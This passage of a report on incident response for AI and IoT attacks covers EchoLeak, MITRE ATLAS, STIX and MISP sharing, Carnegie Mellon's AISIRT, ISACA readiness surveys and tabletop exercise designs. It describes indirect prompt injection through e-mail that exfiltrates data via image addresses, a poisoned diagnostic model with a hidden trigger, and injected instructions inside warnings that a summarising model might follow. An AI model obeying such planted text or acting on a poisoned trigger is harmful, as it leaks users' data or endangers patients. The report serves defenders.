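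Today's rules might not have made EchoLeak public any sooner. Microsoft would not have had to report it under the Cyber Resilience Act, because there was no evidence that an attacker had used it, or under Article 73 of the AI Act, because it had caused no serious harm. Other companies with similar assistants learned about the attack because Aim and Microsoft chose to publish it.

### Warning others without a file or an address

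Defenders of ordinary systems mostly share indicators of compromise, such as the address of a botnet's server. EchoLeak had few useful indicators because the e-mail could come from any sender, the attacker could reword its text for every victim, and the data left through a Microsoft service. A response team can still share other information about such an attack.

| What to share | Example from EchoLeak | What other defenders can do with it |
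|---|---|---|
| The exact text | The wording of the e-mail | Search old logs, until the attacker rewords it |
| The conditions | The assistant reads outside e-mail and internal files together | Work out whether they are exposed |
| The sequence | An outside e-mail, then an answer with a long, unfamiliar image address | Write a detection rule |
| A harmless test | An e-mail that tries to send out only the word "test" | Check their own assistant |
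| A defence | No automatic loading of images in answers | Apply it without waiting for the vendor |

The sequence and the conditions are likely to stay useful longest, because an attacker can change a sentence much more easily than a method. But they take more work to write, and the recipient's software cannot simply load them into a firewall.

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that gives defenders a shared vocabulary for describing them. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, modelled it on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of attacks on ordinary networks. ATLAS assigns each technique a code, groups techniques by the attacker's purpose, and includes case studies. Indirect prompt injection and the poisoning of a retrieval store each have their own code, so a French hospital and a Japanese bank can tell when they are reporting the same technique.

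A useful warning includes the conditions and sequence of an attack as well as its code, because attacks with the same code can need different defenses. EchoLeak and the calendar invitation that opened a window both involved indirect prompt injection, but blocking images would have stopped only EchoLeak, and asking the user to confirm device commands would have stopped only the invitation.

In October 2024 MITRE and a group of companies started a scheme for sharing reports of AI incidents. A company submits a report, MITRE removes identifying details, and trusted members receive the result. The scheme could reveal attacks that no law requires anyone to report, such as the one on the call centre assistant. Pustozerova and colleagues note that MITRE's earlier work on incident reports covers AI systems in general but not features specific to agents, so a member may need to add details of the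 agent's tools, memory and delegation separately.

Response teams already exchange technical warnings in standard formats such as STIX, and they can adapt these to AI. STIX represents an attack as linked objects. For EchoLeak, one object could describe the attack pattern and give its ATLAS code, a second could describe the defence, and a link could record that the defence works against the attack. STIX 2.1 has objects for files, network addresses and e-mail messages, but none for a prompt, a retrieved document or a tool call. A team can define its own, but a recipient's software may not be able to process them.

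MISP is a free platform that many CSIRTs use to store and exchange such information. A team creates an event, adds details and tags, and chooses who may see it, from its own staff to every connected community. MISP automatically links events that contain the same value, so two teams that enter the same server address will find each other. It will not link two injected e-mails with the same meaning but different wording, so the teams would have to find each other through a shared ATLAS tag. The European IRIS project has developed its own tools for sharing information about attacks on connected devices and AI.

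If a warning includes the text of an injected instruction, a model that summarises incoming warnings may follow it. Analysts have long changed a few characters in dangerous web addresses so that nobody can click on them by accident, but a model can still follow an instruction after a few of its characters are changed. The sender can put the text in a separate, clearly labelled attachment, and the recipient can keep that attachment away from any model with access to tools.

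The sender should also limit who receives the attack text while other vendors remain vulnerable. Response teams mark sensitive warnings with FIRST's Traffic Light Protocol, in which red restricts information to the named recipients and clear lets anyone see it. For a flaw like EchoLeak, a team could send the working attack text to affected vendors under red. It could tell other defenders the conditions for the attack and the temporary defence under green, which allows sharing within the security community. Once the vendors had closed the route used to extract the data, the team could publish the full attack sequence.

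## Specialist teams, training and field-tested tools

A warning about a planted document helps only if someone on the receiving team can find the retrieval store, read its change log and judge which entries to trust. Most responders learned their work on servers and networks. To gain these newer skills, an organisation can set up a separate AI response team or add AI specialists to its existing team.

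### A separate team, or specialists in the existing one

A separate team can learn models in depth and keep its own equipment for replaying attacks. But it isn't always clear at first which team should handle an attack. The theft of Drift's tokens might well have gone to an AI team because Drift was an AI chat agent, although the work was revoking tokens and searching Salesforce logs. The hidden instruction that started a conveyor at night would probably have gone to the people who look after the conveyor.

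Whether to set up a separate AI team also depends on the number of cases. Suppose a company handles 200 security incidents a year, ten of which involve an AI system. To have one AI responder on duty at all hours, it would need about five people, since a week has 168 hours and each person works around 35. Each of them would handle two AI incidents a year, too few to stay in practice. The company would do better to train two or three of its existing responders and keep its AI engineers on call. A large AI provider, whose customers report problems every day, has enough cases to occupy a separate team.

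*The AI Security Gap*, an article from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, also argues for including AI in existing incident response. Cisco's *Relentless Defense* (2026), a survey of 8,000 security practitioners, offers some indirect support. Asked what would have made the biggest difference in their last incident, six in ten named a problem in their own organisation, such as disconnected teams, fragmented data or missing skills. A separate AI team might supply the skills, but it would also add one more team to connect. The survey is not conclusive, because Cisco sells security products and did not ask specifically about AI teams.

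### Carnegie Mellon's AI team

The best-known separate team belongs to Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which also runs the CERT Coordination Center. The university announced the team in November 2023 in *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*, saying it would respond to AI incidents and lead research on them. At a 2024 conference, two of the team's leaders, Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill, described its first six months. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*, the team began partial operations in August 2023 and full operations that October. It focuses on AI systems that defence and national security organisations use.

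The AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) has four parts: a group that responds to incidents, a set of tools for discovering vulnerabilities, a framework for managing them, and a service that tracks current threats. Its members include system and database administrators, network engineers, threat researchers and AI practitioners. The team leader must be able to explain technical findings to the people affected. Other specialists join when a case needs them, and the Software Engineering Institute described the team at its founding as coordinating experts from across the university. The team is less separate from ordinary response teams than its name suggests, because it took its structure and rules from them and AI practitioners are only one of several groups in it.

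McIlvenny and Touhill's main lesson was that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities and can occur anywhere in a system. They thought existing security processes were mature enough to build on, but found that the complexity of AI systems made triage and diagnosis harder. They also found that the tools for finding vulnerabilities were not yet good enough and that AI developers needed training in secure development. McIlvenny expected at least 20% of the team's structure to change.

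These lessons support adding AI skills to existing teams, since most of the old procedures apparently still worked. However, the lessons are the judgement of two people who run the team. Infosecurity Magazine's account doesn't include the number of cases or the response times, so it can't show whether AISIRT resolved incidents faster than an ordinary CSIRT would have.

AISIRT's founding announcement linked it to President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the team was still active in July 2026. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes the team's part in FLARE-AI, an open-source platform for reporting flaws in AI systems. Anyone can fill in a form on the website, which produces a report in a standard machine-readable format. The finder then chooses where to send it, such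 as a developer, a government agency or the CERT Coordination Center. If it goes to the center, experts there and in AISIRT review it, look for other products with the same weakness, and arrange disclosure with the companies affected.

This work by AISIRT helps when someone reports a flaw to only one of the many vendors it affects. Taking over the response to a live attack, such as one on a hospital, is a different job. AISIRT's record is therefore less useful than its name suggests to a company deciding whether to set up its own AI team for live incidents.

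### What organisations report about their readiness

Judging by ISACA's annual survey of September 2026, most organisations have not rehearsed either kind of arrangement well. The survey covered 1,888 security professionals worldwide, including 494 in Europe (Lagonsin, 2026, *European cyber teams understaffed as AI threats rise*). *Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (Hinton, 2026) compared the two groups.

| Answer | Worldwide | Europe |
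|---|---|---|
| Organisation has run no AI incident exercises | 64% | 71% |
| Organisation runs them regularly | 8% | 5% |
| Expects an attack within a year | 45% | 54% |
| Highly confident in the team's detection and response | 42% | 39% |

In the European results, only 3% of respondents said their organisation had mature, formal runbooks (detailed playbooks) for AI incidents, and 30% said it had not started to address how it responds to them. Mascellino (2026), in *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*, presents the 71% figure as applying to all organisations, but the worldwide figure is 64%.

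Hinton warns that the gap between 5% and 8% may reflect sampling, but in random samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce either that gap or the larger one. A more serious problem is that the samples were probably not random, because ISACA usually surveys its own members and certificate holders. The percentages are also shares of respondents, several of whom may work for the same large company.

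Self-reports can understate or overstate readiness. An employee may not know about an exercise in another department, which would make the 71% too high. Someone who helped write a runbook may call it mature although nobody has used it. The 3% amounts to about 15 people, and the survey did not test their runbooks. Worldwide, 48% either said their organisation had no AI playbook or did not know whether it had one, and a responder on duty during an incident would be in much the same position either way.

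In a separate survey, ISACA (2026) polled more than 3,400 people in security, audit, privacy and related work. Of these, 56% did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, and only 12% said their organisation had a documented shutdown process that it tested regularly, as ISACA reported in a later article. An organisation could measure its shutdown time in an afternoon by switching off a test copy of the system.

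In the September survey, 45% of respondents said their profession lacked the skills to operate language models securely, up from 33% in 2025 and 24% in 2024. The increase may partly reflect wider use of these models, since people tend to notice a missing skill only when they need it.

### The JCDC exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented incident without touching real systems. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) held two on AI in 2024. The first, in June, lasted four hours and brought more than 50 AI experts from government and industry to a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. Scale AI hosted the second in San Francisco in September, which used an invented incident in the financial sector.

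Both exercises dealt mainly with cooperation between companies and government, such as who should share which information and when. JCDC used them to develop its playbook for AI incidents, which it published in January 2025. Tabletop exercises suit this work because people from different organisations can discover in a few hours that they use the same word for different things. CISA's accounts of the exercises do not include response times or a comparison with teams that had not taken part, so it is unknown whether the exercises improved anyone's response.

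### An exercise for a poisoned model

An organisation can design its own exercise around a system it depends on. The hospital that uses a model to rank 600 scans a day is a good candidate, because its doctors can look through only 450 a day without the model.

The designer first writes down what happened in the scenario and keeps it from the players. In this case, an attacker poisoned the supplier's training data so that the model ranks any scan with a small mark in one corner as routine. The designer then prepares the clues, the decision each clue should force, and the times an observer will record.

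| Minute | Clue | Decision it forces | Time to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A doctor finds an urgent scan at the bottom of the list | Is this one error or an incident? | Until someone opens an incident |
| 15 | Two more cases appear, both from a scanner that had a software update last week | Withdraw the model for one scanner or for all? | Until no patient depends on the model's ranking alone |
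| 35 | The supplier replies that the model's hash matches and nothing is wrong | Accept this, or ask for training records and an older version? | Until the team has saved the scans, rankings and model version |
| 60 | The clock jumps to the next day, and 150 scans are waiting | Which scans can wait? | Until a doctor with the authority to decide has done so |
| 80 | Another hospital, with scanners of a different make, reports the same errors | Whom to warn, and what to say about the cause? | Until the first notice goes out |
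| 100 | The supplier offers a corrected model | What must it pass before doctors use it again? | Until the team has written its criteria |

The scanner's update is a false lead. A team that settles on it as the cause at minute 15 may withdraw the model for that scanner only, and the clue at minute 80 then shows the consequences. The designer should also write a second version in which the update is the cause and there has been no attack. If the players know that either version is possible, they can't declare an attack just because they are in a security exercise. The observer can also note whether the first notice gave a cause that the team had not yet established.

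Players should receive only the records that the hospital actually has. If they ask which model version ranked a certain scan, someone should look it up in the hospital's logs while the exercise continues. If nobody can find the answer, the hospital has found a gap in its preparation, and the players have to continue without the answer, as they would in a real incident.

Most exercises also give players far too little irrelevant material. SANS, a security training company, draws lessons from an incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, where responders had to work through more than 17,000 events. Many contained an AI agent's reasoning or test code that looked like malware. A designer could hide the six clues among a few hundred ordinary complaints, old alerts and notes from other cases. SANS also recommends rebuilding from copies known to be clean rather than trying to reconstruct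 an attack that an agent may have partly invented. The players could face that choice too, if the hospital has a clean copy.

### An exercise for a hijacked device fleet

An exercise on connected devices should include physical consequences, because these determine how quickly the team must respond. Suppose the same hospital has 300 electronic door locks that the manufacturer manages through its cloud service. An attacker has stolen an administrator's login to that service and can unlock any door. The locks themselves have not been compromised, so a team that examines or resets them will lose time.

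The exercise starts at 02:10, when a nurse finds the pharmacy door open. The lock's log shows a valid command. Ten minutes later, four more doors open, and the manufacturer's help desk is closed until 08:00. If the team cuts the connection to the cloud, the locks will keep their last settings, but cards issued that day will not work. The players must decide who may cut the connection, which doors need a guard first, and how staff with new cards will reach their patients. They must also make sure nobody blocks a fire exit.

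The observer should record separate times for noticing, deciding and acting. If the nurse reports the door at 02:25, the team decides to cut the connection at 02:40, and the last door is secure at 03:05, the three stages took 15, 15 and 25 minutes. The hospital could not tell from the 55-minute total alone whether it needs a better alarm, a clearer rule about authority, or more guards at night.

Part of the exercise should use real equipment. In a tabletop discussion, players will accept that locks keep their last settings when they lose the connection, but some might open. The team can check this with three spare locks on a test network. It should also call the manufacturer's emergency number, since a number that worked when the hospital signed the contract may now lead to a recorded message.

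When the hospital repeats the exercise, it needs a new scenario of similar difficulty. Otherwise, a faster response may show only that the players remember the answer. The scenarios should also cover attacks on the AI or IoT system itself. Hinton lists three topics of AI exercises from ISACA's survey: exposure of sensitive data (24%), AI-assisted phishing and fraud (23%), and misuse of generative AI by employees or insiders (21%). A team can practise all three without having to decide whether to withdraw a model or disconnect a fleet of devices.

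### The tools of the IRIS project

The European Union's IRIS project, which ran from 2021 to August 2024, combined this kind of training with a set of tools for response teams, organized into five modules. CORDIS, the EU's service for publishing research results, describes them in *artificial Intelligence threat Reporting and Incident response System*, the project's final report.

| Module | What it is for |
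|---|---|
| Automated Threat Analytics | Collects data from connected devices, detects attacks on them and on AI systems, and supports response and recovery |
| Collaborative Threat Intelligence | Stores and shares information about attacks |
| Data Protection and Accountability | Protects shared data and records who did what with it |
| Enhanced MeliCERTes Ecosystem | Connects operators of essential services with response teams |
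| Virtual Cyber Range | Trains responders on simulated systems |

The modules could work together to handle an attack on a driverless shuttle bus. Suppose someone alters a road sign so that the shuttle's model misreads it. The analytics module detects that the shuttle's behaviour no longer fits its surroundings, assesses the risk and proposes a response, such as handing control to a remote driver. The project describes its response to attacks as only partly automated, so the shuttle operator's staff approve the proposal. They then send a description of the attack to the national CSIRT, which can warn other cities with the same shuttle.

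The project extended MeliCERTes, a platform the EU had already funded for cooperation between its CSIRTs, instead of asking teams to adopt a new one. The shared records use a distributed ledger. Several parties hold copies of it, so none of them can change an entry without the others noticing. This could help settle a later dispute between a transport company and a CSIRT about when the company reported an attack, but it would not ensure that the original report was accurate.

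The analytics module also draws on honeypots made from digital twins, which the project used to develop detection models. However, an unconvincing twin can reveal that the system is a decoy. For example, an attacker who breaks into a copy of a tram's signal controller may leave or send false clues after noticing that the signals never wait for a real tram.

The cyber range is an isolated network on which trainees can practise against attacks on AI and machine learning. CORDIS calls the project's online training and exercises the first designed to prepare response teams for attacks on AI and connected devices across borders. Unlike in a tabletop exercise, trainees on a range have to carry out their decisions, so they see when a command fails. Every team can also face exactly the same attack, which makes their times comparable. However, a range costs much more to build, and it can't reproduce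 human problems such as a tired doctor or a supplier who doesn't answer.

### The city pilots

IRIS tested its tools in three pilots. Each had two rounds over six months, so that users' comments on the first could improve the second. CORDIS's *Raising the roof on cybersecurity for emerging cyber threats in smart cities* describes what each pilot was meant to protect.

| Pilot | System | Aim |
|---|---|---|
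| Barcelona | Connected devices and controls at a tram station, where trams, bicycles and pedestrians cross | Prevent accidents and reduce the risk from attacks |
| Tallinn | A driverless shuttle and its remote control centre | Identify attacks, recover automatically and inform the authorities |
| Tallinn and Helsinki | Electricity grids in two countries | Help operators and authorities decide together during an attack that crosses a border |

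The partners included researchers, public bodies, small security companies and large service providers, and five CERTs took part as associates. The three systems were a good choice because a mistaken shutdown of any of them could cause harm, and the electricity pilot required people in two countries to agree on a response.

The published results include much less information about performance. CORDIS describes the protected systems but not the individual attacks, and it gives no detection rates, false alarms or response times. According to the final report, the project achieved all its objectives and most of its publicity targets. The report lists 21 "key exploitable results", while the later article gives the number as 22. Some are tools, and others are the pilots or bundles of services that the partners could offer to customers.

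The pilots showed that the tools could run together in realistic surroundings, which is difficult with so many partners. To show that the tools improve response, the project would have needed to compare, for instance, operators who faced the same attack with and without them. Comparing the two rounds is not enough, because the second-round players had also had more practice.

It is also unclear which of the tools stayed in use after the funding ended. Sofia Tsekeridou of Netcompany-Intrasoft, one of the project's partners, told CORDIS that the extended MeliCERTes platform was easily accessible, but CORDIS names no response team that has used it or any of the other modules. That may be as much because response teams publish little as because few adopted the tools. Kassim, Li and Arief, who found little about how national CSIRTs regard their tools, also searched for the teams on GitHub, a website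 where programmers publish code, and found profiles for 12 of the 100 national CSIRTs in their study. They left out 25 websites that were not in English and made this search in August 2021, so the number may be higher today, but a project that builds tools for such teams evidently has little published experience to learn from.

### Which remedies researchers have tested

Research on incident response has concentrated on people and organisations. In *A Taxonomy for Cybersecurity Incident Response Influence Factors*, Biege, Brockhoff and colleagues (2026) selected 105 academic studies that met their standards from 457 publications, then sorted every factor these studies had linked to better or worse response.

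| Human factors | Share | Factors in the surroundings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | 32% | Management | 19% |
| Awareness of current threats and risks | 23% | Tools, data and infrastructure | 16% |
| Collaboration | 19% | Procedures, playbooks and policies | 16% |

The shares measure how often researchers studied each factor, not how much it matters. For example, only three of the 105 studies dealt with responders' ability to handle stress, but 68% of respondents in ISACA's survey said their job had become more stressful over five years. The findings were also hard to classify. Agreement between the researchers who classified them, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.39 to 0.72 only after they merged several categories and rewrote others.

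The review offers little guidance on AI. It covers literature only up to May 2024 and excludes papers whose main contribution is a new tool or process, which would rule out much of the work from a project like IRIS. One study it quotes traced the difficulty of adopting security technology mainly to human and organisational problems, including too little training, money and support from executives. If the same is true of AI tools, a team that buys a detector without training anyone to use it will gain little.

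In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) used interviews and a workshop to ask more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research what AI security should prioritise next. The participants ranked playbooks and frameworks for AI incidents third for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. They ranked sharing information about incidents second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

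Such rankings can help a funder choose, but they record opinions. Three of the researchers also work for Irregular, which tests the security of AI systems, so they have a commercial interest in standards for such testing, which ranked second for cost-effectiveness. The researchers disclose this conflict, and RAND, the research organisation where several of them work, had independent reviewers look for bias. The conflict matters less for incident playbooks, which are less obviously something Irregular would sell.

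| Remedy | Strongest support so far | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| A separate AI team | Carnegie Mellon's has run since 2023 | Similar incidents handled by separate and mixed teams |
| AI incident exercises | JCDC used two to develop a playbook | Teams with and without training, on a new scenario |
| AI playbooks | Experts rank them highly, and CoSAI has published samples | The same attack with and without the playbook |
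| The IRIS tools | Three pilots showed that they run together | Operators with and without the tools |

None of this supporting evidence comes from a controlled comparison of responses. Such comparisons are possible in this field, at least when an internet provider has many cases, because Çetin and colleagues ran a trial that randomly assigned infected customers to quarantine.

A trial of training would need more teams than any of these projects tested. Suppose the time teams take to contain an attack has a standard deviation of 20 minutes, and training shortens it by 15 minutes on average. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 28 teams with the training and 28 without. They could run the same attack for all 56 on a cyber range like the one IRIS built, then train the untrained teams so that nobody misses out. Finding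 56 teams should be feasible, since FIRST lists more than 600 CSIRTs and one of the IRIS partners runs a community of 500 security chiefs from 29 European countries.
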